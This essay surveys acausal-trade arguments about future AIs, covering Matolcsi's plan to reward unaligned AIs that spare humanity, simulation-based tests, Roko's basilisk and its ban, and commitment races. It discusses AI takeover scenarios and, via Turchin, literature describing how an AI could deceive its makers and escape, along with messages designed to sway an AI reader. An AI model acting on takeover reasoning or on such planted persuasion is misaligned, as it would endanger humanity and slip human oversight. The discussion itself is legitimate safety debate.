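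Matolcsi replied that a young AI would find it just as hard to tell which histories were likely. Suppose civilizations align their AI half the time, and each one that succeeds runs two simulations of a takeover. For every two civilizations there is then one real takeover and two simulated ones, so an AI that knows only this should assign a 2/3 chance to being in a simulation. The AI would also know many details about its world, such as the strength of gravity and the names of the people who made it. Each detail is surprising, but equally so in a real world and in a convincing simulation, so these details should not change the AI's estimate.

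After a long exchange, Matolcsi offered to bet $100 that a panel of judges would side with him. Soares conceded the point while they were working out the terms. He accepted that the winners could look for real aliens who were about to lose control of an AI and use that AI for the test, so they didn't have to invent anything. He also agreed that an AI should accept the deal if it couldn't tell invented worlds from real ones. But he thought the disguise was then unnecessary, because the winners could openly offer the alien AI one star for the survivors and another for itself. On this view, humanity's best hope is that an AI sells us to aliens, some of whom might treat us well.

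Another commenter, dxu, remained unconvinced, arguing that nearly all the worlds simulators might invent would correspond to nothing real, so an AI that started from the simplest explanation of what it saw could rule most of them out. Soares agreed that a superintelligence would be hard to fool. Matolcsi's scheme reduces this difficulty by making the AI decide while it is young. The simulators would also control everything it perceived, and could interfere with its estimate of how likely humanity had been to win. Matolcsi isn't sure this interference would be ethical.

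An AI that suspected it was in a simulation would still have to work out who was running it. Crows or ancient relatives of crocodiles might have produced a successful civilization in some branches, perhaps more often than humans did. One commenter asked why an AI should try to please human simulators rather than these others. This is a new form of the problem of many gods, but here the AI has some evidence. Matolcsi pointed out that people have written about their fear of AI and their wish to reward one that spares them, whereas crows had no such thoughts about primates fifty million years ago.

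### A pledge that nobody can enforce

Matolcsi wanted to commit himself in advance because he didn't trust his future self. Once he and his friends were safe, ten planets might seem too much to give up for people in a branch he would never see. Wei Dai answered that nothing anyone does today can bind the people who will live after a superintelligence arrives. A child might vow to spend all his money on comic books if he ever became rich, but the adult would ignore the vow.

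Matolcsi replied that a child who vowed to spend only a hundred-millionth of his future wealth on toys would probably keep his word. Dai doubted the comparison for two reasons. Future people may not feel that they owe their former selves anything. And a hundred-millionth means little to a rich person today because extra money soon loses its value, whereas future utilitarians could turn every planet into more of what they value most. Another commenter argued that the AI wouldn't know whether humanity would keep the pledge either, and might put the chance at 50 per cent. That would be more than enough in the easiest case, where humanity had an even chance of winning and would run one simulation that offered ten planets. The AI should then spare people if it saw more than a 10 per cent chance that humanity would keep the pledge.

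Greenblatt identified a deeper difficulty. Most of the sacrifices the AI makes to spare people come during the takeover and soon after it, when it may not be good enough at prediction to know what humanity's successors would do. It would have to rely on what people had written beforehand, and it would read the same essays whether or not those successors were going to hand over planets. The successors would therefore lose nothing by keeping them. The young AI is in the same position as today's helper, because it cannot check whether its picture of its partner is accurate. Greenblatt thought a binding and well-specified commitment could solve this, but Dai considers such a commitment impossible.

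The successors might pay anyway because they want to save people in other branches, as Matolcsi does now, or because they follow UDT and honour the deal they would have wanted to make. Matolcsi eventually agreed with those who advised against firm commitments. He promised only that, if humanity won, he would remember how frightening the danger had been.

Habryka pointed out that even if everyone keeps the pledge, trade can only move resources from worlds where humanity wins to worlds where it loses. Trade multiplies the value of success in aligning AI but can't replace that success, and if humanity wins in no world, it has nothing to offer. The deal also wouldn't prevent every death in worlds where an AI takes over. Matolcsi expects that an AI in a hurry would still use weapons of mass destruction if they improved its chances of taking over, because the whole universe is worth far more to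 it than ten planets.

### Later variants

*If one surviving civilization can rescue others, shouldn't civilizations randomize?* (2025) bears on Soares's worry that similar civilizations will all fail together. Suppose a thousand of them must choose between two ways of aligning AI and think the first has a 60 per cent chance of being the one that works. If all choose the first, there is a 40 per cent chance that nobody is left to rescue anyone. If each tosses a coin, about 500 will succeed whichever method works, and each will need to rescue only one other. Each civilization lowers its own chance of success from 60 to 50 per cent, but a rescuer will almost certainly exist.

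Another 2025 post, *Karma Tests in Logical Counterfactual Simulations motivates strong agents to protect weak agents*, describes "karma tests", in which simulators would reward any strong agent for treating kindly the weaker ones at its mercy. This resembles the norms that Critch expects distant civilizations to share, but it gives a powerful AI something to gain by following them. The tests would use logical counterfactuals, cases in which some fact of logic or mathematics is different. Such simulations might influence an AI that had proved humans were bound to lose, since it could no longer be sure that its proof held outside the simulation.

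*Will reward-seekers respond to distant incentives?* (2026) discusses AIs that learned in training to pursue reward. Matolcsi's scheme would work on such an AI if it cared about rewards from simulators it had never interacted with. But the AI would then also be open to offers from anyone else who might be simulating it, including people who wanted it to do harm.

Tom Davidson, who researches how advanced AI may change the world, has suggested that civilizations would use simulations for acausal trade. If so, they would have most reason to simulate decisions that matter to possible trading partners, such as how a victorious AI treats the people it has defeated. An AI facing that decision would therefore have more reason to suspect it was simulated than an AI doing routine work. Matolcsi thinks people living shortly before an AI takeover should also suspect that they are in a simulation. He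 doubts that this should change how they behave, because in his scheme the simulators are testing the AI and may expect nothing from the people around it.

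## Threats instead of offers: Roko's basilisk

Matolcsi proposes offering an AI planets, without any threats. In the best-known argument about dealings with a future AI, the AI threatens people. Roko, a regular LessWrong contributor, posted the argument on 23 July 2010. Readers later named it Roko's basilisk, after the legendary reptile that kills with a glance, because just reading it was supposed to put you in danger.

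### What Roko argued

Roko had a friendly singleton in mind. Yudkowsky had proposed building an AI that would pursue humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. Roko worried about how such an AI might treat people who had been slow to help.

1. About 150,000 people die every day. A benevolent AI could save many of them, so it would want to have come into existence as early as possible.
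2. Donations to work on existential risks, which threaten humanity's survival, make it more likely that people will succeed in building such an AI.
3. People would donate more if they expected the AI to punish those who held back.
4. The AI may therefore have committed itself to punishing everyone who knew about these risks and gave less than all of their disposable income.

People who had never heard of existential risk would be safe, since nobody responds to a threat they don't know about. Those who had thought about the threat would be in the most danger, because they would be best able to model the AI. *Roko's basilisk*, an article on RationalWiki, which is hostile to LessWrong, explains that the AI could punish a simulation of someone who had died long before. That possibility would frighten only people who regard a simulated copy as themselves.

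Roko called the punishment unjust, but thought it was the kind of injustice a utilitarian AI would commit. He suggested escaping it by buying a lottery ticket with a firm resolve to donate any winnings. If the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics is right, the ticket wins in some branch, and Roko thought this would satisfy the AI.

He mainly concluded that nobody should build an AI with this goal. He wanted an AI that couldn't use punishment to influence people who were reducing existential risk. A commenter said that threats of torture were more likely to bring a mob with pitchforks to the developers' gates than to raise money for them, and Roko replied that he sided with the mob. Later accounts often reversed his purpose. The RationalWiki article introduces the argument as a reason to support the AI's development, although it also quotes Roko's wish to change the AI's goal. In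 the television comedy *Silicon Valley*, a programmer says he is working on an AI because of the basilisk.

### How the threat is supposed to work

Suppose Alice can read the program that Bob will run after she has acted. Leaving him money would cost her 1 unit, and his punishment would cost her 20. If the program makes Bob punish her for not paying, and she is certain that he will exist, she does better by paying.

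Whether Bob would punish Alice depends on how he makes decisions. As the Alignment Forum page explains, if Bob follows CDT, he wouldn't waste resources punishing a choice already made. Alice can see this in his code, so she keeps her money. If Bob follows a logical or updateless theory, he has a reason to punish her, because what he decides now is what she foresaw when she read his code.

An LDT agent repays past help for the same reason. So anyone who expects a reward from such an AI has to explain why they shouldn't also expect punishment.

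Part of the answer is that the AI pays for rewards when people help and for punishments when they don't. Let b be the AI's gain from one person's help and k the cost of punishing one person who refuses. Let t1 be the chance that a person helps if the AI is the kind that punishes, and t0 the chance that they help if it is not. Punishing is worth t1 × b − (1 − t1) × k to the AI and not punishing is worth t0 × b, so punishing is the better policy when

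(t1 − t0) × b > (1 − t1) × k.

If b is 100, k is 1 and nobody would help without the threat, the threat is worthwhile only if more than one person in 101 gives in. If only one in a thousand did, the AI would gain 100 units from that person and use up 999 punishing the others. Attracting the same helper with a reward might use up only one unit. Threats therefore become more attractive relative to rewards as the share of people who give in rises.

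### Why it fails against real people

Yudkowsky made most of the standard objections, in an angry reply to Roko and in a calmer explanation on Reddit in 2014. The simplest is that punishing people uses up resources and can't change the past, which is why a CDT agent wouldn't do it. Yudkowsky didn't rely on this objection alone, because theories that recommend cooperating with a twin in the prisoner's dilemma, including his own, cast doubt on it.

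His stronger point was that an AI gains most if people fear the punishment but the AI never carries it out, because it then gets their help and saves the resources. Alice can rule out such a bluff because she has read Bob's program. A real person would have to know an unbuilt AI well enough to tell whether it would punish or only seemed likely to. Yudkowsky wrote that "literally nobody on Earth", himself included, knew enough to become a target for this kind of blackmail, even if they tried.

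This is Soares's objection to rewards, applied to punishments. If people would be just as afraid of an AI that was bluffing, t1 and t0 are equal, so the left-hand side of the condition is zero and the AI gains nothing by punishing them. The objection is harder to overcome for threats, because people who hope for a reward have a reason to learn what the AI will really do and base their help on it, while people who fear punishment have no reason to gather the knowledge that would make the threat work. Yudkowsky told his readers not to think about blackmailers in that much detail.

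A person who would ignore a threat also gives the AI no motive to make one. The RationalWiki article argues that an accurate simulation of such a person would show the AI that punishment was pointless, and that an inaccurate one wouldn't be a copy of that person. This defence is weaker for someone who would give in, but their ignorance of the AI still protects them, since they would have been just as afraid of an empty threat.

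Yudkowsky also denied that an AI with humane values would torture anyone. If he had expected a particular design to do so, he said, he would have built a different AI. As with rewards, one can just as easily imagine an AI that makes the opposite demand, a weakness Roko acknowledged in 2020.

### Telling threats from offers

Offers and threats both make one party's treatment of another depend on what the other does. They differ in how the results compare with what would have happened if the first party had never considered a bargain. An offer leaves those who accept it better off than in that case, and those who refuse no worse off. A threat leaves those who refuse worse off, and usually leaves whoever carries it out somewhat worse off too.

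Suppose a person loses 1 unit by helping an AI, and the AI gains 10. The AI can offer a reward worth 5 units to the person, or threaten a punishment that would make the person lose 20. The AI would lose 1 unit by giving the reward or carrying out the punishment. The table shows each side's gain or loss compared with having no bargain, with the person's result first.

| | Person helps | Person refuses |
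|---|---|---|
| AI offers a reward | +4, +9 | 0, 0 |
| AI threatens a punishment | −1, +10 | −20, −1 |

If the AI knows that the person gives in to threats as readily as they accept offers, it makes a threat, because it gains 10 from a threat and only 9 from an offer. The person then loses 1. If the person refuses everything, the AI has no reason to propose anything and neither side gains. If the person accepts offers but refuses threats, the AI gains 9 from an offer and loses 1 from a threat, so it makes the offer and the person gains 4. This outcome is stable because neither side can do better by changing its policy alone.

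The person's resolve doesn't have to be perfect. If p is the chance that they give in, a threat is worth 10p − (1 − p) = 11p − 1 to the AI. An offer is worth 9, so a threat is better only if p is more than 10/11. Even an AI that couldn't make an offer would gain from a threat only if p were more than 1/11.

Yudkowsky called the policy of accepting beneficial trades and ignoring blackmail an "obvious equilibrium", but admitted that nobody had formally proved it. The Alignment Forum page describes the general problem of defining an equilibrium without blackmail as unsolved. One difficulty is that the policy works by preventing threats. Once someone has made a real threat, a victim who refuses loses 20 instead of 1, which is why Schwarz thinks one should pay a blackmailer who demands $1.

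### Disputed baselines and races to commit

Whether a policy counts as an offer or a threat depends on what the AI would have done if it weren't bargaining, and this baseline is often unclear. Suppose an AI gives a planet to everyone who helped it and nothing to anyone else. This is an offer if the AI would otherwise have kept all the planets, but a threat to withhold one if it would otherwise have given everyone a planet. People today would see the same policy in both cases and couldn't tell which it was.

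An AI could also try to disguise a threat by rewriting its own goals so that it wanted to punish non-helpers for its own satisfaction. It would then punish them even with no bargain at stake, so the punishment would no longer count as a threat under the definition. To avoid this result, one has to base the baseline on the AI's goals before the rewrite and ask why it changed them.

The line is also hard to draw when two parties get nothing unless they agree on how to divide something. Suppose they are splitting $10 and one of them demands $6. This is an offer of $4 compared with no deal, but it may look like a threat to someone who thinks $5 is fair. Yudkowsky would respond as Lena could to Fast, here by agreeing with a probability slightly below 5/6, so that demanding $6 yields slightly less on average than the $5 from an even split. Announcing the demand early doesn't help the party making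 it, because the response depends only on the size of the demand.

Daniel Kokotajlo is less confident that such policies will prevent trouble. In *The Commitment Races problem* (2019), he considers agents that choose purely by expected consequences and don't care how their present options came about. They are bullies who make threats whenever the victim might give in and is unlikely to retaliate, but also cowards who give in to credible threats unless they have a reputation to protect. Each therefore wants to commit before the other does. In the game of Chicken, for example, two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel wins, unless the other has just done the same.

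Committing first in this sense depends on how much each agent has learned about the other when it commits, not on the date. An AI built in 2050 could still "move first" against someone alive today if it resolved to punish non-helpers before considering how people would respond. But if people had ignored the threat, the AI would then have to carry out punishments that gained it nothing. That is a reason for the AI to think before committing, although if it thinks for too long, another agent may commit first.

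Commitments to refuse threats can also go wrong when two parties disagree about what counts as a threat. In one of Kokotajlo's examples, two AIs rewrite themselves to punish bullies severely. One counts any demand for more than the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, while the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. When they meet years later, each judges the other a bully, and their commitments force them into all-out war.

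*CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes work on this problem at the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies how to prevent catastrophic conflict between AIs. Suppose two AIs can each bind a successor to demand 60 per cent of a disputed resource, and each needs time to verify what the other has done. Both may commit before seeing the other's commitment, and their demands would then total 120 per cent. A safe Pareto improvement changes the agents' bargaining strategies in a way that makes all of them better off, whatever strategies they started with. It can reduce the damage from a conflict without requiring them to agree on what is fair. However, DiGiovanni warns that AIs might lock in commitments incompatible with such an improvement before anyone proposes it.

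People are much worse than AIs at committing themselves in advance, which limits what they can promise and how firmly they can refuse. Kokotajlo once resolved to be updateless from then on, and was later glad that this had not really been possible.

### The deletion and the ban

Roko had written that one person at the Singularity Institute, Yudkowsky's research organization, was already having nightmares about such punishments. Yudkowsky called Roko an idiot and deleted the post and its comments within hours. A notice on the site said that the post had caused "actual psychological damage to at least some readers", and banned the topic. Roko left LessWrong and deleted the rest of his posts. When he briefly returned a few months later, he wrote that he wished he had never learned about these ideas.

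The ban lasted until October 2015 and made the argument famous. Moderators removed discussions full of counterarguments, so worried readers had trouble finding any. Some emailed RationalWiki's editors for help, and the editors wrote their article partly in response. *Slate* magazine called the basilisk "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time" in 2014, and the webcomic xkcd joked about it later that year. In *xkcd on the AI box experiment*, a LessWrong discussion of the comic, several users said the ban had backfired. One thought Yudkowsky should have used Roko's post to teach people why the argument was wrong. Another suggested a page explaining what LessWrong users really thought of it, which the site published the following year.

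Yudkowsky said in 2014 that he had never believed Roko's version. He was shocked that someone who thought he had found an idea that would get people tortured had immediately put it on the internet. He also feared that some variant might work, and saw no benefit to readers that could justify even a small risk. He has since called the deletion a huge mistake. His original reply fits this account only partly. In it he doubted that anyone knew enough for the blackmail to work, but he also wrote that Roko had potentially given superintelligences a stronger motive to do extremely evil things. Outsiders could easily conclude from this that he took the argument seriously.

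### How many people believed it, and the distress it caused

Press reports often said that LessWrong's users believed in the basilisk, but offered little evidence except the ban. Most commenters on the original post rejected the argument. In a 2016 survey, 1,469 LessWrong readers said whether they thought it was correct.

| Answer | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 75 | 5.1% |
| Correct, but its conclusions don't apply for other reasons | 339 | 23.1% |
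| Not correct | 1,055 | 71.8% |

Eight of the 75 had also said they didn't know what the basilisk was, and a few people give absurd answers to any survey. Few respondents, therefore, fully believed the argument, but more than a quarter accepted at least part of it.

More people felt uneasy than believed the argument. *Roko's basilisk* reports that 8.8 per cent of respondents said the basilisk had made them anxious at some point, and another 11.8 per cent said it had, but only because they worried about everything. The anxiety was usually brief. Of 1,518 people who said how long they had worried, 93 reported a day or more, including six who reported at least nine months. Anxiety about the basilisk was more common among people with anxiety disorders, especially those with obsessive–compulsive disorder. The respondents chose to take part, so the figures may not be typical even of LessWrong readers.

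Some people still find the idea distressing. Raemon (2023) reports in *Worrying less about acausal extortion* that LessWrong's moderators hear about once a month from a new user who is afraid of the basilisk or something like it. Other users used to reply with reasons not to worry, and the newcomer would then ask about a special case those reasons didn't cover. RationalWiki's article recommends seeing a therapist if the fear persists after you have recognized it as unreasonable, since therapists are used to treating such anxieties.

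In *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?*, the anthropologist Beth Singler traces part of the argument's power to the older religious arguments it draws on. She treats the expectation of a superintelligent being with its own aims as an example of implicit religion, even in a community that openly rejects religion. Long before they hear of decision theory, many readers are familiar with the idea of an all-powerful judge who punishes people for what they knew and failed to do.

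Several people told Critch that thinking about acausal trade had harmed the mental health of someone they knew. He blames the way people present the subject. He believes the harm came mostly from dwelling on the worst possible trades, and that careful reasoning about the subject reveals no powerful dangers of this kind. He recommends thinking about widely shared norms instead of a single hostile partner. One anxious reader, however, commenting on *Worrying less about acausal extortion*, found the idea "a bit more scary" after reading Critch, because he had argued that such dealings don't require simulations and that a whole society of distant agents might take part in them.

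## What the reasoning tells people to do, and ordinary ways to the same end

Roko thought a future AI might punish people who had failed to help it, and concluded that nobody should build such an AI. Other writers have drawn different advice from similar reasoning. Alexey Turchin, who wrote *Message to Any Future AI*, wants people to build AI soon, while Leake wants to slow its development. Buck Shlegeris, of Redwood Research, advises people to promise only that they will think about acausal bargains later.

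| Action | Who recommends it | Premise it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Build AI, or pay for others to build it | Turchin | The AI will treat people well in return for its existence, and needs the deal in order to exist |
| Slow AI down until somebody can align it | Leake | An aligned AI, or the team that made it, will reward those who gave the team time |
| Pledge to pay unaligned AIs that spare humanity | Nelson, Matolcsi | Humanity sometimes keeps control, and the survivors will pay |
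| Write messages to future AIs | Turchin | An AI will read them early and take unlikely possibilities seriously |
| Make AIs that deal well with other AIs | Bostrom, the Center on Long-Term Risk | Other powerful agents will matter, and an AI's makers can influence how it treats them |
| Do nothing now | Yudkowsky, Shlegeris | A wiser successor will exist and can still make any deal worth making |

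The advice about dealing with other AIs includes Bostrom's "Hail Mary" approach, which Turchin summarizes. It would give an AI the goal of following the lead of other AIs that might exist elsewhere in the multiverse, and people would gain only if some of those AIs wanted humans to do well. The Center on Long-Term Risk's work on safe Pareto improvements is less speculative, since AIs that bargain badly could do great harm whether or not anyone trades acausally. Finnveden's work on ECL also gives some reason to care what an AI does for distant civilizations.

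Changing a single premise can reverse the advice. Turchin would hurry partly because nuclear war or engineered pandemics might destroy humanity before it builds an AI. Suppose people can build a superintelligence now, with a 50 per cent chance that it is aligned, or wait twenty years, which raises that chance to 60 per cent but brings a 4 per cent risk that some other catastrophe ends civilization first. Let v be the chance that an unaligned AI would treat people well in return for being built. Things go well with probability 0.5 + 0.5v if people build now, and 0.96 × (0.6 + 0.4v) if they wait.

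| Chance that an unaligned AI repays people | Chance of a good outcome if people build now | Chance of a good outcome if they wait |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 57.6% |
| 50% | 75% | 76.8% |
| 100% | 100% | 96% |

Building now is better only if v is above about 66 per cent. If Soares is right that people can only guess what the AI will do, v is probably close to zero, and someone who shares Turchin's other assumptions in this example should wait.

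The advice to make a pledge depends just as much on what the survivors are like. If they would do what was pledged anyway out of kindness, or would ignore anything their ancestors had promised, the pledge doesn't change what they do.

### A message for the AI to read

Turchin expects any AI that wants to improve itself to read what people have written about AI. He thinks much of this literature is dangerous because it describes how an AI could deceive its makers, copy itself onto the internet and take over the world, and a young AI might mistake the description for a recommendation. He wrote *Message to Any Future AI* to give such an AI different ideas. The message is mainly for an AI that has started to improve itself but is not yet superintelligent, since a superintelligence could work out the arguments for itself, though perhaps too late to help us.

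Others had tried something similar. The preface to J. Storrs Hall's 2007 book *Beyond AI* is an open letter urging future AIs to keep the consciences that people give them. The artist George Widener makes complicated pictures out of numbers, hoping that future AIs will enjoy them and keep humans around.

Turchin's message is meant to give an AI practical reasons to cooperate with people and to make it doubt that its world is real. It also lists unsolved philosophical problems that might stall a hostile AI. Turchin also argues that the AI would gain almost nothing from the atoms in our bodies. Turchin estimates that a space station needs about 10 tons of material per person, or 100 billion tons for all of humanity. The Earth weighs 60 billion times as much, and other solid material in the inner solar system roughly doubles the supply. An AI could therefore house everyone using less than one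 part in 100 billion of the matter within easy reach.

The message also proposes a deal, which Turchin calls "AI Elf". People would build a superintelligence as soon as they reasonably can, and in return it would spend at least a thousandth of its resources on treating them well, whatever its goals. Elsewhere he suggests that a millionth would be enough, which for an AI in control of a galaxy would be the energy of about 100,000 stars. He thinks almost any AI would want this deal, because the greatest danger to an AI that doesn't exist yet is that people never build it, or build a different one.

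The reward goes to everybody. Turchin considered giving helpers more, but thought that a large difference would in effect punish everyone else and bring back Roko's basilisk. Because everyone gets the same reward, nobody has a selfish reason to help unless their help happens to decide whether the AI exists. Someone who gives $1,000 to an AI project gets the same treatment as a neighbour who gives nothing.

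An AI would also have little reason to reward people for creating it if it knew they would have done so without a deal. Turchin imagines that without one, people would ban AI research and then die in some other catastrophe. But companies are already building AI for profit, and they would carry on if nobody had ever thought of the deal.

Turchin puts the chance that his message, or a more sophisticated one, makes an unsafe AI safer at around 1 per cent. He doesn't expect it to work on an AI that wrongly believes it is already benevolent, or on one whose makers designed it to ignore very unlikely possibilities. He also worries that other people could use such messages to manipulate an AI. To pre-empt them, he claims that at least one of several remarkable statements about himself is true, including that he is a messenger from the owners of the simulation and that he knows how to create miracles.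 Because he explains why he is making these claims, even a fairly naive AI might not believe them. An AI that did believe them would also be vulnerable to anyone who later published a bolder message.

### Reasons to promise very little

Shlegeris commented on Matolcsi's plan to reward AIs that spare humanity. He thought people should commit only to thinking carefully about the argument after a superintelligence arrives, and to carrying out the plan if it still seems good. He called acausal trade "potentially really scary" and saw no need for stronger commitments.

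Matolcsi, who didn't trust his future self to follow through, feared that a promise to think carefully would be too weak. He suggested promising to go ahead if no serious new downsides had appeared and the benefits and drawbacks were still roughly what they had seemed in 2024. He accepted that an unconditional promise would be a mistake while nobody knew how to handle blackmail.

People could exploit such a promise. If humanity pledges a thousandth of the future to any AI that could have killed everyone and chose not to, somebody could build a dangerous AI just so that it could hold back and claim the share. A better pledge would exclude AIs built for this purpose, but people would have to think of that loophole, and every other one, before they bound themselves.

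Greenblatt doubts that anyone needs to make a commitment, except under fairly narrow assumptions. Wei Dai doubts that anyone can make one, as he argued with the example of a child and his comic books. Another commenter, Ben Pace, had known a few adults who made such commitments to themselves, but said he wouldn't believe most people who told him they would follow through.

Yudkowsky advises people to leave any acausal trade worth making to an aligned AI, which would understand the terms much better than we do. This is good advice about deals that can wait, such as rewarding AIs that spared people in another branch of history. Following it means refusing the original bargain, because a helper has to act before the AI exists. In *xkcd on the AI box experiment*, a user called bogus reached much the same conclusion for a different reason. To bogus, AI disasters seemed most likely to come from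 ordinary failures, so it made sense to work on an AI that would pursue our values. Another user, wedrifid, pointed out that refusing to deal with a threatening AI doesn't necessarily make a person safe, since other people's behaviour matters too.

Critch's view also gives people little new to do. He argues in *Acausal normalcy* that this kind of reasoning mostly supports norms people already endorse, such as respecting other people's boundaries. People can follow these norms without having heard of acausal trade.

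### Rewards that need no acausal trade

A helper who wants a reward may not need an acausal bargain to get one. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, has discussed dividing future resources according to what people contributed. Christopher King's *Acausal Now* describes a market in certificates for good deeds. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) considers contracts that people could sign before AI transforms the world. The table compares these ideas with three others.

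| Arrangement | Who pays | What makes the promise credible | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI designed to reward its builders | The AI | Its builders choose its goals | They fail to give it the goals they intended |
| Successors who value reciprocity | Future people, or an aligned AI acting for them | Most people already believe in returning favours | They lose control of the future, or spend it on other things |
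| Division by past contribution | Everyone else, through smaller shares | An aligned AI would want people to have had good incentives | It encourages reckless attempts to save the world |
| Tradable certificates | Investors now, and a final buyer later | Investors lose money if they misjudge later demand | The final buyer never appears |
| Retroactive funding | Philanthropists | They announce the prize in advance and have the money | They run out of money or change their minds |
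| Early agreements | Whoever comes out ahead | Courts, monitoring or AI systems enforce the terms | The winner becomes too strong for anyone to hold to the deal |

In an online discussion of Roko's basilisk, one participant asked why rewarding an AI's builders should need acausal trade. Somebody who buys stock in an AI company gets a share of its profits because the law protects shareholders, and an AI's designers could design it to reward them, as people design any other tool to do what they want. Someone else replied that an AI friendly to all of humanity might help everybody equally instead of spending extra resources on its builders.

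This arrangement has a great advantage for an outside helper, who can deal with the designers instead of the AI. The designers already exist, have reputations and can sign contracts. But the designers must be able to give the AI the goal they promised, and if they can do that reliably, they have solved much of the problem that makes unaligned AI dangerous. The arrangement also gives everyone a reason to race to be among the builders of the first such AI.

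Hubinger similarly worries that if people expect the owners of AIs to keep what the AIs produce, they will try to gain control of AIs when they could be working on aligning them. He also rejects equal shares for everyone now alive, because this would give the present generation power over all later ones. An aligned AI could instead use resources wherever they did the most good, but then nobody today would have an extra incentive to help.

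Dividing resources by past contribution creates that incentive. Hubinger would also direct resources to where they do the most good, since the people who helped most in the past may not use their wealth well in future. He thinks it would be better still to ask an aligned superintelligence what to do. He describes the incentive as acausal because a future division can influence people only if they anticipate it now. But a society that thinks contributors deserve more could reward them without accepting any theory of acausal trade.

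One reader objected that rewarding actual results would encourage gambling. Suppose Omar can take charge of an AI project that has a 10 per cent chance of saving the world and a 90 per cent chance of killing everyone. If he leaves it to somebody else, the chance of success is 15 per cent. An ordinary survivor gets 1 unit of resources, and whoever saves the world gets h. If Omar cares only about his own resources, he takes charge when

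0.10 × h > 0.15 × 1,

which means when h is more than 1.5. Even a reward only slightly more than half as large again as everyone else's share would lead him to choose the more dangerous plan.

The reader suggested rewarding people for the good they had reason to expect from their actions, or keeping the largest rewards fairly small. Another reader proposed that people who endanger the world should lose part of their share, in proportion to the fraction of timelines their actions destroy. The first reader answered that this wouldn't deter Omar. A sound plan would probably work in about 99 per cent of timelines, so he would lose hardly anything, and an unsound one would leave almost nobody alive to reduce his share.

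### Selling the credit for good deeds

King accepts that people probably can't make acausal bargains with superintelligences, but thinks they could trade with aliens at about our level of technology. *Acausal Now* gives the example of aliens whom humanity will meet one day and who may like giant cubes. Someone builds a cube today and issues a certificate of impact, a tradable claim to the credit for building it. Investors buy the certificate hoping that the aliens will eventually pay for it.

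The price depends on what people expect the final buyer to do. If there is a 10 per cent chance that someone will eventually pay $20,000, the certificate is worth about $2,000 now, less a discount for the wait. Even an investor who doubts that the aliens exist can profit by selling to someone more hopeful. The builder gets money straight away and doesn't have to predict what the aliens will do.

The builder can also hedge. Suppose a cube costs $1,000 to build, and a prediction market sells 90-cent contracts that each pay $1 if nobody ever buys the certificate. The builder spends $9,000 on 10,000 contracts. If no buyer appears, the contracts pay $10,000, which covers the cost of the cube and the contracts. If someone buys the certificate for $20,000, the builder is $10,000 ahead. The hedge transfers the risk to whoever sells the contracts.

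People could also sell certificates for AI safety work in the same market. King expects many alien civilizations to value such work, since a rogue AI from Earth might threaten them too, and a certificate needs only one willing final buyer. But every earlier investor relies on being able to resell the certificate, while the final buyer pays for a deed that is already done and receives only the credit for it. A singleton in that position faces the same choice as in the original bargain and could just as easily decline. King also worries that American financial regulators might shut down a market that used real money, and suggests a play currency that people can convert only into donations.

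King then describes trades with fictional characters, using stories in place of simulations. One reader called this wishful thinking, because an author can cancel the deal and the character can't stop them. The reader compared the character's position to that of a human facing a superintelligence.

Retroactive funding replaces the unknown final buyer with a philanthropist who already exists. The founders of Impact Markets, now called GiveWiki, considered a system for AI safety in which funders would pay after humanity had survived another year, after advanced AI had arrived, and after a year of living with it. Funders could form a chain, with each buying from the one before. The founders tried for about two years to start something like this, but they couldn't find anyone to provide the money after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022. FTX's founders had financed a good deal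 of work on AI safety.

### Whether the future will reward safety workers

Thomas Kwa, another AI safety researcher, asked in an online post how to plan responsibly for retirement if advanced AI might end property rights. Habryka replied that if things go well, many people will want to reward those who helped. He expected to spend some of his own resources on such rewards and on simulations of the past. He didn't think helpers needed to keep records, because a superintelligent humanity would be very good at working out who had done what.

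Kwa was pessimistic, partly because of history. He had asked Claude, Anthropic's AI model, how societies treated their benefactors, and its answer was that they often gave honours but rarely wealth. Darwin and Marie Curie are honoured with statues and prizes, but their descendants receive no continuing payments. Thomas Jefferson died in debt. Campaigners against slavery and for women's votes mostly received recognition late, if at all. Germany's payments to Holocaust survivors and America's to interned Japanese Americans were large and came long after the event, but they compensated victims rather than rewarding helpers. A participant in the discussion gave the long tradition of granting wealth and titles to victorious commanders as a counterexample. But rulers who did this usually expected to need more victories, and a singleton would not.

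History may be a poor guide to a society so rich that it would hardly notice the expense. But Kwa also doubted that people would see a point in paying. Most don't believe that rewarding someone afterwards for a single act creates an incentive, and he thought the incentive would work only if both sides believed in it as firmly as in property rights. He would have felt better if an AI company, a government or anyone else likely to control much of the future had ever mentioned paying at least 10⁻⁸ of all future resources for each "microdoom" averted.

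A microdoom is a one-in-a-million chance of an existential catastrophe. Preventing a catastrophe that was otherwise certain would avert a million microdooms, so at Kwa's rate the total reward could reach 1 per cent of everything. One person's reward would depend on how many microdooms they averted, which *microdooms averted by working on ai safety* roughly estimates. Its model, which it describes as extremely naive, assumes that the risk from AI is above 20 per cent and that each new worker adds less than the one before. Under these assumptions, an additional career in AI safety averts 49 microdooms, though the result depends heavily on how many people already work in the field.

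At Kwa's rate, that career would bring about one two-millionth of all future resources. If a star system is 10⁻²⁴ of the total, as Soares says, the reward would be roughly 5 × 10¹⁷ star systems. A rate a million times lower would still bring about 500 billion, as many as a large galaxy contains. A reward far smaller than Kwa asked for could therefore still attract people, if they believed they would receive it.

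Habryka thought it was normal to reward good work after the fact, even if it was a one-off, and that people would find an employer who refused mildly sociopathic. Someone else said they had never heard of a workplace that rewarded good work after the employee had left. Kwa pointed out that employers have reputations to protect. He thought the comparison would fit if the US government had already announced that it would award galaxies to people who did a lot of good.

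They also disagreed about decision theory. Habryka compared the idea that later rewards can motivate earlier acts to the theory of evolution, which people tend to accept as they become better informed. Another participant replied that intelligence doesn't guarantee philosophical competence, and that even if future people rejected causal decision theory, the correct theory might imply that rewarding people who lived before superintelligence creates almost no incentive. Nobody can calculate this yet because nobody has formalized the theories well enough. Habryka agreed that the incentive might be that small but thought it unlikely. He estimated a chance of about 70 per cent that a civilization that came through safely would spend a decent amount on such rewards.

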